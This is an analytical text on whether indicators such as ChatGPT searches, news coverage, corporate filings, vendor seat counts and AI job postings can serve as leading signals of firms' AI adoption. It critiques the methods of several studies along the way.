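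### Searches for ChatGPT

Daepp and Counts (2024), in *The Emerging AI Divide in the United States*, used billions of Bing searches from December 2022 to May 2023 to compare how often people searched for ChatGPT across US counties. In the median county, about 6.2 of every 10,000 searches contained "chatgpt" or "chat gpt". Rates were highest on the West Coast and lowest in Appalachia and the states along the Gulf of Mexico. Education was the strongest predictor. A county one standard deviation above average in its share of college graduates had about 1.4 times the rate of an otherwise similar county.

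Daepp and Counts compared states' rates of Bing searches for ChatGPT with Google Trends to check that Bing users were not unusual. The correlation was 0.86, so states with more ChatGPT searches on Bing largely had more on Google too. This supports using Bing data to measure interest in ChatGPT by state, but it doesn't show how many firms in each state used it. The correlation also compares places, not months, so it cannot show whether changes in searches come before changes in adoption.

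One result in the study suggests that these searches were not mainly about work. With education and other characteristics held constant, counties had about 8% fewer ChatGPT searches for each standard deviation increase in their share of technology jobs. The Google data showed no significant relation. If searches mostly came from people using ChatGPT in their jobs, counties with more technology jobs should have had a higher search rate. This evidence is weak because education and technology jobs tend to go together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

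Some people search for a product's name because they have read about it and are curious, some want to use it for homework or to plan a holiday, and others already use it and find searching the quickest way to reach the site. An office worker and a student searching for the site this way produce identical queries. If search volume dips every time schools close, many of the searches probably come from students.

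The last group causes another problem, because regular users eventually bookmark the site or install the app. Suppose a product has 100 users, 80 of whom reach it through a search engine. A year later it has 150 users, but only 60 still search for it. Searches have fallen by 25% while use has risen by 50%. Employees whose company builds an assistant into their email or word processor may never search for it.

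Daepp and Counts call search a "crude proxy" for use and limited their study to the first six months partly for this reason. They add that regions with the most interest would drop out of the search data first, making the gap between regions look smaller than it is. Over a longer period, a region could fall in the search rankings because its people had become regular users and stopped searching.

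An analyst could test search volume directly against surveys of AI use at work. One check is whether states with more searches later had higher adoption rates in the BTOS, and another is whether a jump in searches improved the next few forecasts of adoption. The first result would be easier to get because education probably raises both searches and use, so only the second would show that searches lead adoption.

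### News coverage

US newspaper coverage of AI rose sharply after 2022. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) plots an index of articles in about 2,000 US daily newspapers that mention both the economy and AI or a related term such as "machine learning". The index averages 100 for 2015 to 2021, and the chart's scale runs to 2,500, which suggests that the index peaked at roughly twenty times that average.

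Adoption grew much less than news coverage. It rose roughly fivefold between Highfill and Samuels's estimate for 2018 and the BTOS figure for the start of 2026, though the two figures are based on different questions. An adoption rate cannot exceed 100%, but the number of articles has no upper limit, so the two would not normally grow at the same rate. The size of a surge in coverage is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change in adoption.

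The timing gives somewhat more support to news coverage as a leading indicator, since coverage surged before most of the measured growth in adoption. However, this is a single episode, and the release of ChatGPT is an obvious common cause of both.

News coverage can also surge for a week over a new model or a lawsuit without changing what any company does. *The macroeconomic effects of AI uncertainty* (2026) builds a related index from newspaper coverage of uncertainty about AI and finds that it rises sharply around notable AI developments. Articles about the economy and AI also include stories about share prices, layoffs and data centers, and a newspaper may publish more of these articles because adoption has disappointed.

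News coverage can also prompt searches. Thoenes and Gores, in *Attention, Media and Fuel Efficiency*, found that local news coverage and changes in gasoline prices both caused people in 19 US metropolitan areas to search for hybrid cars. An analyst who sees coverage and searches rise together may therefore be counting the same burst of attention twice. The paper also found, in separate state-level data, that hybrid adoption was related to searches, which supports a link between attention and buying, at least among consumers.

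### Online discussion and the job market

The content of writing about AI provides more information than the number of mentions. *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (Cao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) draws on news articles and Reddit posts that describe uses of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Each item is labeled with the occupation of the people who would use the model. These labels make the collection more useful than a count of searches for "ChatGPT", which doesn't show the searchers' occupations.

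Cao and colleagues tested whether discussion about an occupation helps predict four outcomes in that occupation: the number of job postings, net hiring (people starting jobs minus people leaving, as a share of the workforce), how long people stay in a job, and how long they are out of work between jobs. The data came from the job site Indeed and about 4 million LinkedIn profiles, and the formal tests covered 13 occupational groups from June 2022 to June 2024. They used Granger tests, which check whether one series improves predictions of another that are based only on its own past. They call discussion a reliable leading indicator because it preceded changes in the job market by one to seven months.

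That conclusion is too strong given the number of tests. Thirteen occupations, four outcomes and two sources of discussion give 104 pairs of series. If Cao and colleagues tested each pair at all seven lags they report, they ran 728 tests. About 36 would be significant at the 5% level by chance, or about seven at the 1% level they used for the chart of job postings. They mention no correction for multiple testing.

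The series are also short. Two years of monthly data give 25 readings, and an equation with seven lags of each series has 15 coefficients to estimate. Some of the results are scattered enough to look like chance. News coverage predicts time out of work one month ahead for business occupations, five months ahead for legal ones and seven months ahead for sales. For job postings in education, the paper reports a lag of about seven months in one passage and a response within one month in another.

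The results for net hiring are harder to dismiss. Reddit discussion preceded changes in net hiring in six occupational groups, mostly by one to three months, and news did so in four of the same groups. Cao and colleagues also made forecasts for months outside the data used to fit each model, which is an appropriate check. But they fitted each model to only ten months of data, leaving at most 15 one-month forecasts per series. They also ran these comparisons for all 104 pairs at two horizons, so about ten of the 208 would pass at the 5% level by chance.

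Another explanation is the economy. US job postings fell after mid-2022 as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, and technology companies cut back on hiring. Discussion of language models surged a few months later. Cao and colleagues began their tests in June 2022 to avoid the sharpest break, but the slowdown continued into the period they studied. Because discussion surged only once, during a long decline in hiring, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

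Hiring and tenure do not measure AI use, so even a perfect result would not have shown that discussion predicts adoption. Hiring can fall for many reasons, and a firm can adopt AI without changing its headcount. Cao and colleagues also track something closer to adoption, the share of new jobs in which somebody moves from other work into a role involving generative AI. They plot this share beside the volume of discussion and report that surges in discussion "precede and coincide with" its growth, but they did not include it in the formal tests.

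## Company filings and vendor announcements

Securities filings come from the organizations themselves, whereas anyone can search for AI or write about it. US listed companies file annual and quarterly reports as well as reports of major events, and many of these filings now discuss AI. A company may mention AI because it uses it, plans to use it, sells it or worries about new regulation, and counting mentions alone does not distinguish between these reasons.

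### Separating use from other mentions

Karasan set out to separate them for companies that were in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at any time from 2017 to 2025. A keyword search of 33,064 filings, with about 22.9 million sentences, found 26,279 passages to analyze. Each passage was a sentence with an AI term, plus the sentences just before and after it.

To count as an operational disclosure, a passage had to identify an AI technology, name the filing company or one of its units as the user, state what the company used it for, and make clear that the company already used it. For example, a statement that the company uses machine learning to route customer requests qualifies, but a plan to develop such a system does not.

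A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, classified every passage three times, and a passage counted as operational if at least two runs found operational use. The model labeled 3,049 passages as operational. A human annotator then checked 1,000 passages. Based on that check, about 590 of the model's operational labels were wrong, and it had missed about 1,886 other operational passages. Correcting for both errors gives a total of about 4,345, or 16.5% of all passages.

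That estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 14.0% to 19.0%. Much of the uncertainty comes from passages in which none of the three runs found operational use. The main audit sample included 350 of 22,703 such passages, so each represented about 65 on average, and a few borderline judgments could shift the total noticeably.

The corrected figures show that mentions of AI grew much faster than reports of its use.

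| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.31 | 185.38 | 6.3-fold |
| Operational disclosures per 100 filings | 7.55 | 24.94 | 3.3-fold |
| Operational share of AI passages | 25.76% | 13.45% | |

If reported use had grown in line with mentions, there would have been about 48 operational disclosures per 100 filings (7.55 × 6.3), nearly twice the actual number. About 89% of the additional passages did not report current use. Most of the growth was in a category that combines uncertain cases with general discussion, such as standard risk warnings and comments on the market. The share of passages that described planned use stayed at 6 to 7%.

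Mentions of AI rose before reported use. In 2023, AI passages increased from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while operational disclosures stayed at about 9. Operational disclosures rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. This looks like a lead of about a year, but it is a single episode in annual data, and Karasan does not present it as a tested lag.

The annotation is the weakest part of the method. One person labeled the first 200 passages, and an AI-assisted review then changed the labels on 68 of them. The records don't show whether AI also helped correct the other 800. No second person labeled the passages independently, so it is unclear how often two careful readers would agree. It is harder to attribute the fall in the operational share to annotation errors, because the errors would have to differ between the two periods, and the share also falls by about half in the model's uncorrected labels.

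Karasan had no outside evidence of use, which is a larger problem for measuring adoption. Several passages can describe the same system, and a company that uses AI without reporting it is not counted. Operational disclosures also include AI in products that a company sells, so some describe what the company supplies to others rather than how it does its own work.

### Scoring companies from their annual reports

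Measuring an adoption rate requires classifying companies rather than passages. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) did this for 510 companies from 2016 to 2025 in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*. They extracted the paragraphs containing AI terms from each annual report and used the language model GPT-5-mini to score the company from 1 to 5 for that year.

| Score | What the report has to show | Example from 2024 |
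|---|---|---|
| 1 | No current adoption | Everest expects AI regulation to raise its costs |
| 2 | Exploration or early preparation | Best Buy trains employees in AI |
| 3 | AI in specific products or processes | Fiserv uses AI in customer service and against fraud |
| 4 | AI in production, with expected financial results | FedEx links AI to its efficiency program |
| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and performance | Meta uses AI across its products |

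The share of companies scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. Eleven percent scored a 5, and two thirds of those were technology companies.

The 21% depends heavily on the cutoff Yu and colleagues chose. They describe a score of 3 as a pilot, but Fiserv received a 3 for stating that it currently uses AI "in a variety of ways," which is adoption by any ordinary definition. Among banks, 8% scored a 4 or 5 in 2025, but 92% scored at least a 3. The 21% is therefore closer to a measure of integration than of adoption. Even as a measure of integration it is flawed, because a company has to connect AI with financial results to move from a 3 to a 4, so the score partly reflects how the company presents itself to investors.

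Yu and colleagues checked their scores against two outside sources. Across industries, average scores for 2023 and 2024 correlated at 0.76 with adoption rates in the BTOS. The correlation with the share of businesses paying for AI on the Ramp platform rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.87 in 2025. The scores therefore rank industries in roughly the right order. But like the comparison of ChatGPT searches across states, these correlations don't show whether the scores change before or after adoption does. Both outside sources also consist mostly of much smaller companies.

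Karasan's figures show similar growth, with operational disclosures per filing rising about 4.4-fold between 2022 and 2025. But both studies use annual reports from largely the same companies, so their agreement is better evidence of the text analysis's reliability than of actual AI use.

The timing of operational disclosures can be compared loosely with the BTOS. According to Yu and colleagues, the share of firms using AI under the survey's old wording rose by 2.3 percentage points in the year to October 2024 and by 4.0 points in the year after. Operational disclosures, by contrast, grew slightly more in 2024 than in 2025. The disclosures may have led adoption by some months, or large companies may have moved earlier than small ones, but two yearly changes are too few to tell.

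Vague statements about a company's own AI are not a reliable early sign of specific ones. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* (2026) sorted disclosures by 6,934 US listed companies into substantiated claims about the company's own AI, weak claims, and passages with no valid claim. Weak claims were associated with later substantiated ones, but 77% of the companies that made a substantiated claim had not previously made a weak one.

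### Claims, hiring and share prices

Executives can speak more freely on earnings calls than in filings, and they mostly use that freedom to talk about the future. About 95% of the discussion of AI and productivity on calls from 2000 to 2025 concerned future gains, compared with 75% of other discussion of productivity, according to a St. Louis Fed study reported by the trade publication CIO Dive. Calls could be a useful leading indicator if these expectations led to action.

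*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared executives' talk about AI with AI staffing at 721 US listed companies outside the information and technology industries. AI washing is the practice of exaggerating or inventing AI investment. Li measured how much executives talked about current in-house AI investment in their prepared remarks from 2016 to 2024, and used résumé data to find the share of each company's positions that involved AI.

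Companies that talked more about AI tended to have more AI staff later, but large companies with plenty of money may do more of both. Li therefore also compared each company with its own past, and found no detectable growth in its AI workforce in the two years after its executives began to talk more about AI. The relationship had held before 2019 but weakened considerably afterwards.

One objection is that a company describing a current investment may already have hired the staff. A later version of Li's paper measured talk about future plans instead, and past talk still did not predict AI staff. A stronger objection is that a company that buys finished AI tools may not need AI specialists.

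Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found a similar gap at about 2,300 Chinese listed companies between 2018 and mid-2025. Their measure of claims combined the frequency of AI terms with a vision-language model's rating of how far the company's charts and slides exaggerated. They compared it with an investment index built from three components:

- the share of invention patents among the company's new patents
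- growth in software, data and related assets on the balance sheet, relative to revenue
- the share of total pay that went to technical research staff

When Wen and Guo compared each company with itself over time, stronger claims did not predict a higher index over the next four quarters. Among companies with poor access to finance, stronger claims preceded slightly lower investment. However, the index covers much general research and development, so a company could start using AI without raising its index.

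Share prices help explain why companies might exaggerate. In the Chinese data, a one-standard-deviation increase in claims went with an extra return of about 1.25% in the days around an earnings announcement. After 180 days, claims alone no longer had a significant effect. For companies that Wen and Guo flagged for strong claims and weak investment, the same increase went with a return about 7 percentage points lower.

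The later fall does not prove that investors discovered the exaggeration. Wen and Guo flagged companies partly by their investment over the following four quarters, which nobody could have known at the time. A company in trouble may cut investment and lose market value for reasons unrelated to AI. Li's results for the United States are similar and have the same weakness. AI talk was associated with higher share prices at first, but with worse returns over 270 and 360 days at companies that had no AI staff in any of the following four quarters.

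Announcing a move into AI can sharply raise a company's share price in the short term. Dhanorkar, who studies corporate sustainability, writes that shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose by 600% after it vaguely announced such a move in April 2026, much as some companies had profited from blockchain announcements in 2017. A surge in such announcements may therefore follow a rise in AI share prices rather than precede a rise in AI use.

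Investment data have recently given a more favorable picture of corporate optimism about AI. In October 2024, Bass, Dueholm and colleagues reported in *AI Hype or Reality?* that talk of AI on earnings calls had risen sharply without a similar rise in capital and research spending. By 2025 spending was growing, and Kalyani and Li (2026) found in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* that the growth came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI.

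But this spending is weak evidence of adoption. Yu and colleagues found no clear relationship between their adoption scores and capital spending, and they traced the technology sector's surge to fewer than six companies. Those companies were mainly building data centers and buying chips. Their optimism preceded or accompanied growth in the supply of AI, which other organizations may not use.

### The Presto Automation case

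Presto Automation sold a voice system, Presto Voice, that took orders at restaurant drive-throughs. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the company had misled investors about the product. The order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), covers statements made between November 2021 and May 2023.

Until September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on another company's technology, which Presto described as its own. Presto then introduced its own version, which only turned speech into text. Workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order, but Presto claimed in five registration statements, the documents a company files to offer securities, that the product eliminated human order taking. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

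Presto also reported that its system completed more than 95% of orders without intervention, but that figure counted only intervention by restaurant staff, not by the workers abroad. A precise number can therefore be as misleading as a slogan when the company does not explain what the number measures.

The case also shows how long a false signal can last. Presto corrected its statements between October and December 2023, after it learned of the investigation, and the SEC issued its order more than a year later. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC ordered the company to stop violating the law but did not fine it, taking its poor finances into account.

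### Whether legal liability makes filings more reliable

Yu and colleagues use annual reports partly because the law prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements in them. A regulator can check a specific claim, such as that a company uses AI to detect fraud, but a promise in a press release to "embrace AI" is so vague that it could hardly be false. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, also assume that companies word annual reports cautiously and exaggerate in promotional material.

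*What Corporate AI Text Measures* found that companies' claims about their own AI were associated with later AI patents, whereas raw keyword counts were not. This offers some support for relying on specific claims. But this more detailed measure did not improve predictions for companies outside the group used to estimate the model, so it has not yet been shown to work as a leading indicator.

The Presto case shows that companies sometimes make false claims in filings despite the risk of liability. But Presto's filings gave the SEC specific statements to check against the facts, which probably deters some other companies from doing the same. Liability may inflate the raw count of AI mentions, because a company can protect itself by warning investors about AI risks whether or not it uses AI. Companies also have little reason to report every routine use of AI.

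Specific operational disclosures in filings are likely to contain fewer false reports of AI use than press releases, but also to miss many companies that use AI. The size of the difference in false reports is unknown, and measuring it would require checking filings and press releases from the same companies against records of what they used.

### Customers, seats and active users

AI vendors can see adoption across many organizations, but they choose which figures to publish. A customer is usually an organization with a contract, and a seat is a license for one person. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees orders 2,000 seats and gets 500 of them free for the first three months, and 600 employees use the product in a given month. The vendor could report one customer, 2,000 seats sold, 1,500 paid seats or 600 monthly active users.

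Microsoft has published several such figures for its AI products, including Copilot, its family of AI assistants.

| Measure | Microsoft's figure | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of AI across all products | About 900 million (October 2025) | How many used it for work |
| Monthly active Copilot users | 150 million (October 2025) | How many had a paid business license |
| Paid business seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot | 15 million (January 2026), 30 million (July 2026) | How many license holders use it |
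| Copilot customers on usage-based billing | Up more than 75% in a quarter (October 2026) | How many there were to begin with |

The October 2025 figures come from a report by CIO Dive. Three months later, Microsoft disclosed its number of paid business seats for the first time, at 15 million (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). The 900 million users are 60 times that number. Both figures could be correct, but only the seat count shows that organizations had paid for the assistant. The seat count leaves out employees who use the free Copilot Chat, so it misses some use at work.

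Microsoft's Copilot had 30 million paid seats by July 2026, up from 20 million a quarter earlier, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). That was about 7% of the 450 million business subscriptions to Microsoft 365, the office software Copilot works with. Many customers were paying 20 to 40% less than the list price of $30 per user per month. Discounts make the growth harder to interpret, because a company may buy discounted seats for employees who are less likely to use them.

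The seat figures allow a rough check on whether announcements precede adoption. Paid seats grew by 5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and by 10 million in the second. In the six-survey BTOS averages, the share of US firms using AI rose by 1.9 percentage points between the spring and early summer, and by 2.5 points in the next period, which began just before the July announcement. In this case, the jump in seats was a correct sign of faster adoption.

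However, the BTOS rate was already accelerating, so its own trend would have suggested the same direction, and two changes in the seat count are too few to show that it leads the BTOS rate. The measures also differ in coverage. Microsoft's total includes firms outside the US, and extra seats at a firm that already uses AI don't change the BTOS rate. Seat counts should relate more closely to how intensively firms use AI, or to an employment-weighted rate.

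Testing that would take several years of figures calculated the same way, and Microsoft may not keep publishing them. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that chief executive Satya Nadella highlighted the growth in usage-based billing at the company's October 2026 earnings call. Customers billed this way pay for the AI work they consume, so the amount consumed would be better evidence of use than a license. But a growth rate without a starting number could describe an increase from 100 customers to 175 or from 10,000 to 17,500.

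## Job postings that mention AI

A company that advertises a job usually has a budget for it, so a posting involves more of a financial commitment than a remark on an earnings call. Data companies also collect postings within days of publication. Many US figures on AI postings come from Lightcast, which gathers postings from across the web, and from the job site Indeed, whose economists publish as the Hiring Lab.

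### From advertisements to a percentage

Lightcast collects job postings from about 220,000 online sources, removes duplicates, and labels each posting with the skills it mentions. According to Magrini (2025), in *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*, more than 350 of the labels are AI skills, and a posting with at least one of them counts as an AI job. The AI labels cover machine learning and generative AI, but also robotics, autonomous driving and AI ethics.

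Galeano, Hodge and Ruder (2025), in *By Degree(s)*, applied a similar list of 349 skills to 427.6 million US postings. The share that listed at least one AI skill rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to 1.7% in 2024. They took 294 of the skills from two of Lightcast's own categories and chose the other 55 themselves. One of the 55 is Apache Spark, a data-processing engine that developers often use for machine learning, but companies can also use it without AI.

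Lightcast revises its list of skills every year, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026). If Lightcast applies new skill labels to old postings, the historical series will include early growth that analysts could not have seen at the time. If it applies them only to new postings, each revision may cause a break in the series. Anyone testing whether postings lead adoption therefore needs the figures as Lightcast first published them.

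Indeed's AI Tracker measures the share of Indeed job postings whose text contains an AI-related keyword, as a seven-day average. The share reached 4.2% in December 2025 and 5.4% at the end of April 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026). These levels are not comparable with Lightcast's because the two companies use different keywords and collect different postings.

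The share of postings that mention AI can also rise because employers advertise fewer other jobs. At the end of 2025, Indeed Hiring Lab reported that postings mentioning AI were 134% above their February 2020 level, compared with 6% for all postings. The AI share was at a record high, but the number of AI postings was still below its early 2022 peak.

In other cases, the AI share of postings rises mostly because the number of AI postings grows. On the Australian job site SEEK, advertisements that mention AI skills grew by 72.6% in the year to October 2026, while all advertisements fell by 6.4%, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK's new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. Together, these changes raised the AI share by about 84% (1.726 / 0.936 = 1.84). If total advertising had stayed level, the share would still have risen by about 73%.

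### Firms with at least one AI posting

The share of postings that mention AI gives the most weight to the employers that advertise most. For a measure closer to an adoption rate, Indeed Hiring Lab counted a firm as an adopter if it had at least one posting that mentioned AI. By this definition, adoption rose from about 2% of US firms in 2018 to 5.7% in November 2025.

Adopters were mostly large firms. Indeed ranked firms by how many jobs they posted and calculated the average adoption rate for 2025.

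| Firms ranked by number of postings | Share with an AI posting, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Bottom third | 1.3% |
| Middle third | 2.0% |
| Top third | 11.1% |
| Top 1% | 49.9% |

Part of this difference comes from the definition. If every posting had a 1% chance of mentioning AI, regardless of employer, a firm with one posting a year would have a 1% chance of counting as an adopter, and a firm with 70 would have about a 50% chance (1 − 0.99⁷⁰). Large firms probably do use AI more, as the Census surveys also find, but the table exaggerates the difference. A small firm that uses AI every day but has no vacancies does not appear in the data.

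Indeed also measured intensity, the share of an adopter's postings that mention AI. The average across adopters rose from 25% in 2018 to 41% in late 2025. This average weights all firms equally, so a firm whose only posting mentions AI scores 100% and counts as much as a firm with 5,000 postings. The 41% therefore does not mean that two in five jobs at these firms involved AI. If AI had appeared in 41% of all adopters' postings, those firms would have placed only about a tenth of all postings on Indeed (4.2% / 0.41), which is implausibly few for a group that includes half of the biggest recruiters.

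### What an AI mention means

Employers mention AI for reasons that have little to do with the job. The Indeed Hiring Lab used a text model to sort several hundred thousand postings from July 2024 to June 2025 by the words around each AI term.

- About 52% concerned building AI or using it directly.
- About 25% had no clear theme, and many of these only described the employer as, for example, an "AI-first company".
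- About 14% mentioned AI because the employer used it in recruitment.
- The rest covered systems design, AI-powered services such as chatbots, and software that matches truck drivers with loads.

For some occupations, the most misleading postings are those that mention AI because the employer uses it for recruiting. In food preparation, these made up 95% of the postings that mentioned AI. A restaurant that screens cooks with a chatbot has adopted AI by a broad definition, but its posting is not evidence that the kitchen uses AI. Other postings mention AI only vaguely. Indeed economist Cory Stahle told Axios that many employers "don't necessarily know what they want to do with AI" (*The labor market's surprising bright spot*, 2026).

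The law can also change what employers write. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with 25 or more staff to state in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen applicants. That July, *Ontario* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the share of the province's postings that mention AI had tripled. Some of the increase probably reflects the rule rather than new adoption, since employers that had used such software for years would have had to mention it for the first time. An analyst could estimate how much by removing postings that mention AI only in connection with hiring, or by comparing Ontario with provinces that have no such rule.

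### Checks against other measures of use

Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills*, used a much narrower set of terms. They searched Lightcast postings for product names such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, for phrases such as "large language model", and for the job title "prompt engineer". They left out "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" because employers used both long before generative AI.

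To check the measure, they calculated the share of 2024 postings in each broad occupational group, such as sales or computing, that contained at least one of these terms. They then compared these shares with surveys from the same year that asked workers whether they used generative AI. The correlation was 0.72, so occupations whose postings mentioned generative AI more often also tended to have more workers using it.

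A second comparison by Gulati and colleagues makes that result less impressive. Their measure had an almost identical correlation, 0.724, with an estimate of how useful language models could be in each occupation. That estimate was based on the tasks involved and used no data on who had used AI. Postings may therefore have matched the worker surveys mainly because both distinguish computer-based office work from manual work.

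The share of postings that mentioned generative AI was also far smaller than the share of workers who used it. Lightcast's *Beyond The Buzz* (2025) counted about 80,000 US postings that listed a generative AI skill in 2024, roughly 0.2% of the 37 million or so total postings implied by Galeano and colleagues' figures. In a national survey they cite, nearly 27% of workers had used generative AI at work. New vacancies are not a representative sample of existing jobs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most people who used generative AI at work had jobs whose advertisements did not mention it.

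*Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) compares job postings with what companies told investors. Schubert used a language model to identify companies that said on earnings calls that they had adopted generative AI themselves, excluding those that only sold it or commented on the market. Across broad industries, the share of companies that reported adoption in 2024 explained 45% of the variation in the share of firms with a generative AI posting (a correlation of about 0.67). This is useful support for postings as an indicator because postings and earnings calls have different purposes and readers, though both record what employers choose to say.

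Both checks compare groups at a single date, so neither shows whether job postings come before or after AI use. The comparisons of ChatGPT searches across states and of annual reports across industries also use a single date.

### Building AI and buying it

Whether job postings lead adoption may depend on how a firm gets its AI. A retailer that wants its own system for forecasting demand has to advertise for a data scientist, hire one, and wait while the new employee prepares data and builds a model. The posting appears months or years before anyone uses the system. If the retailer's staff instead start using a chatbot that another company built, they are using AI before any posting mentions it. The retailer may later write a policy and buy licenses, but the chatbot appears in a posting only when a job opens and a manager thinks to mention it.

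Lightcast cautions in *Beyond The Buzz* that even the most current job postings lag behind actual AI use, because millions of workers use AI that was not in their job description when they were hired. Magrini adds that some employers retrain existing staff instead of recruiting, and that others may consider AI skills too common to mention.

Firms that buy AI sometimes post related jobs before they adopt it. A bank, for example, might advertise for a head of AI before it has chosen a product. A firm may change its recruitment because it expects to use AI, and Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) describes separating such anticipation from adoption as a central problem in this research. Many firms also build and buy AI at the same time. Schubert found that companies mentioned outside vendors in about a third of the earnings calls in which they discussed investing in generative AI,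 customizing models in 20%, and preparing or storing data in 18%.

The years to 2019 are the best period for testing whether job postings lead adoption when firms have to build AI themselves. AI jobs were then mainly technical, and 61% of the postings that asked for AI skills in 2019 were in information technology and computer science. Within that field, the share of postings with an AI skill rose from 4.3% in 2016 to 7.6% in 2018. But no regular survey of AI use existed to compare with this rise. The main baseline is McElheran's survey for 2018, in which fewer than 6% of firms used any of five AI-related technologies. Highfill and Samuels, using a different definition, put the rate at 3.4% in 2018 and 5.2% in 2022. If the early postings signaled wider adoption, the growth over the next four years was modest. The postings may still have led adoption at the firms that placed them, but that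 would barely change a national rate.

Indeed Hiring Lab reports that the number of AI postings almost tripled between February 2020 and March 2022 and then fell rapidly. AI's share of all postings also fell, and began to rise again only in mid-2023, more than six months after the release of ChatGPT. In the annual Lightcast data, the share dipped in 2023 and recovered in 2024. Lightcast suspects that large technology employers caused the dip by posting fewer jobs and hiring more for service and operations roles. An analyst who relied on postings in early 2023 would have concluded that interest in AI was fading, while millions of people were trying generative AI for the first time.

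The recovery in postings might still have led formal adoption by firms, because the BTOS rate rose faster in the year after October 2024 than in the year before. Postings could therefore rise after employees start using AI but before managers report its use to the Census Bureau, though this, too, is based on a single episode.

Another test is to compare the number of firms that advertise AI jobs with the number that use AI. If firms no longer need specialists, the first number should fall relative to the second.

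| | Firms with an AI posting | Firms using AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Highfill and Samuels's estimate | about 2% | 3.4% | 0.59 |
| 2018, McElheran's survey | about 2% | under 6% | at least 0.33 |
| Late 2025, BTOS | 5.7% | about 18% | 0.32 |

The ratio fell by almost half if the baseline is the 3.4% estimate, as the build-or-buy explanation predicts, but it may hardly have changed if the baseline is McElheran's survey. The 3.4% estimate is probably the better comparison, because McElheran's technologies included automated guided vehicles, which a warehouse can buy ready-made. The 2025 figure for postings also includes firms that mention AI only as a recruiting tool, so the ratio for firms with actual AI jobs would be lower than 0.32. But Indeed covers only firms that advertise on its site, while the surveys cover employers in general.

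The mix of jobs has changed as well. Lightcast divided postings that mention generative AI into three groups.

| Type of job | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI engineers | 1,620 | 11,160 |
| Other IT jobs | 1,120 | 39,230 |
| Jobs outside IT | 3,220 | 29,045 |

Jobs for engineers who specialize in generative AI made up 27% of these postings in 2022 and 14% in 2024. Many of the other IT jobs probably involve building AI too, so the second row likely mixes jobs that build AI with jobs that use it. The 2022 figures also need caution because ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year. Lightcast's list of generative AI skills includes older techniques such as text-to-speech, which probably explain many of the early postings outside IT.

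The evidence fits the build-or-buy explanation reasonably well for the period after 2022, when employees were clearly using AI before most of the postings appeared. For the earlier period, the claim that postings led adoption is plausible but untested. A direct test would record when each firm first advertised an AI job and when it first used AI, and would analyze firms that built their systems separately from firms that bought them.

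### Remote work as an earlier condition

A firm's investments in earlier technologies might also predict its later AI adoption, even before it advertises any AI jobs. Schubert proposes that firms climb an "organizational technology ladder", on which investments in one technology lower the cost of the next. For example, companies that moved to remote work during the pandemic had to put documents and data online and hire people to run the systems, and some of this could also be useful for generative AI.

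Schubert studied 87,032 US firms with at least ten postings in the 12 months to September 2024. Schubert found that a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of jobs a firm advertised as remote or hybrid in 2021 and 2022 raised the share of its postings that mentioned generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 percentage points. Comparing occupations within the same firm gave an increase of 0.7 points. The remote-work data end before the last quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

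A simple comparison of remote and office-based firms could not establish this effect, because a firm that likes new technology might adopt both. Schubert therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that should push firms toward remote work but have no other influence on whether they adopt generative AI. For each firm, the instrument is

Z = (average share of jobs in the firm's local labor markets that people can do remotely) × (share of the firm's own jobs that people can do remotely)

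with both shares measured in 2019. Consider two insurers with the same mix of desk jobs. One recruits in a city where most employers can offer remote work, and the other in a city of factories. The first insurer has to offer remote work to compete for staff. Two warehouse companies in the same cities feel little of this pressure, because their workers can't pack boxes from home. The analysis controls for each of the two shares separately, so the estimate relies on the extra difference between the insurers beyond any difference between the warehouse companies. It then asks how much more often firms mentioned generative AI for each point of remote hiring that this pressure produced.

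The instrument strongly predicts remote hiring. The result also holds with a second instrument based on commuting times, and when San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle are excluded. The remote hiring predicted by the instrument does not explain which firms were already increasing their AI hiring between 2017 and 2019.

There are still reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The instrumental estimate is 4.06, while an ordinary regression with the same controls gives 0.35, less than a tenth as much. Schubert explains the gap by saying that firms that choose remote work for their own reasons tend to be less likely to adopt generative AI. That is possible, but the original worry was the opposite, that enthusiasm for technology leads firms to do both, which would make the ordinary estimate too high.

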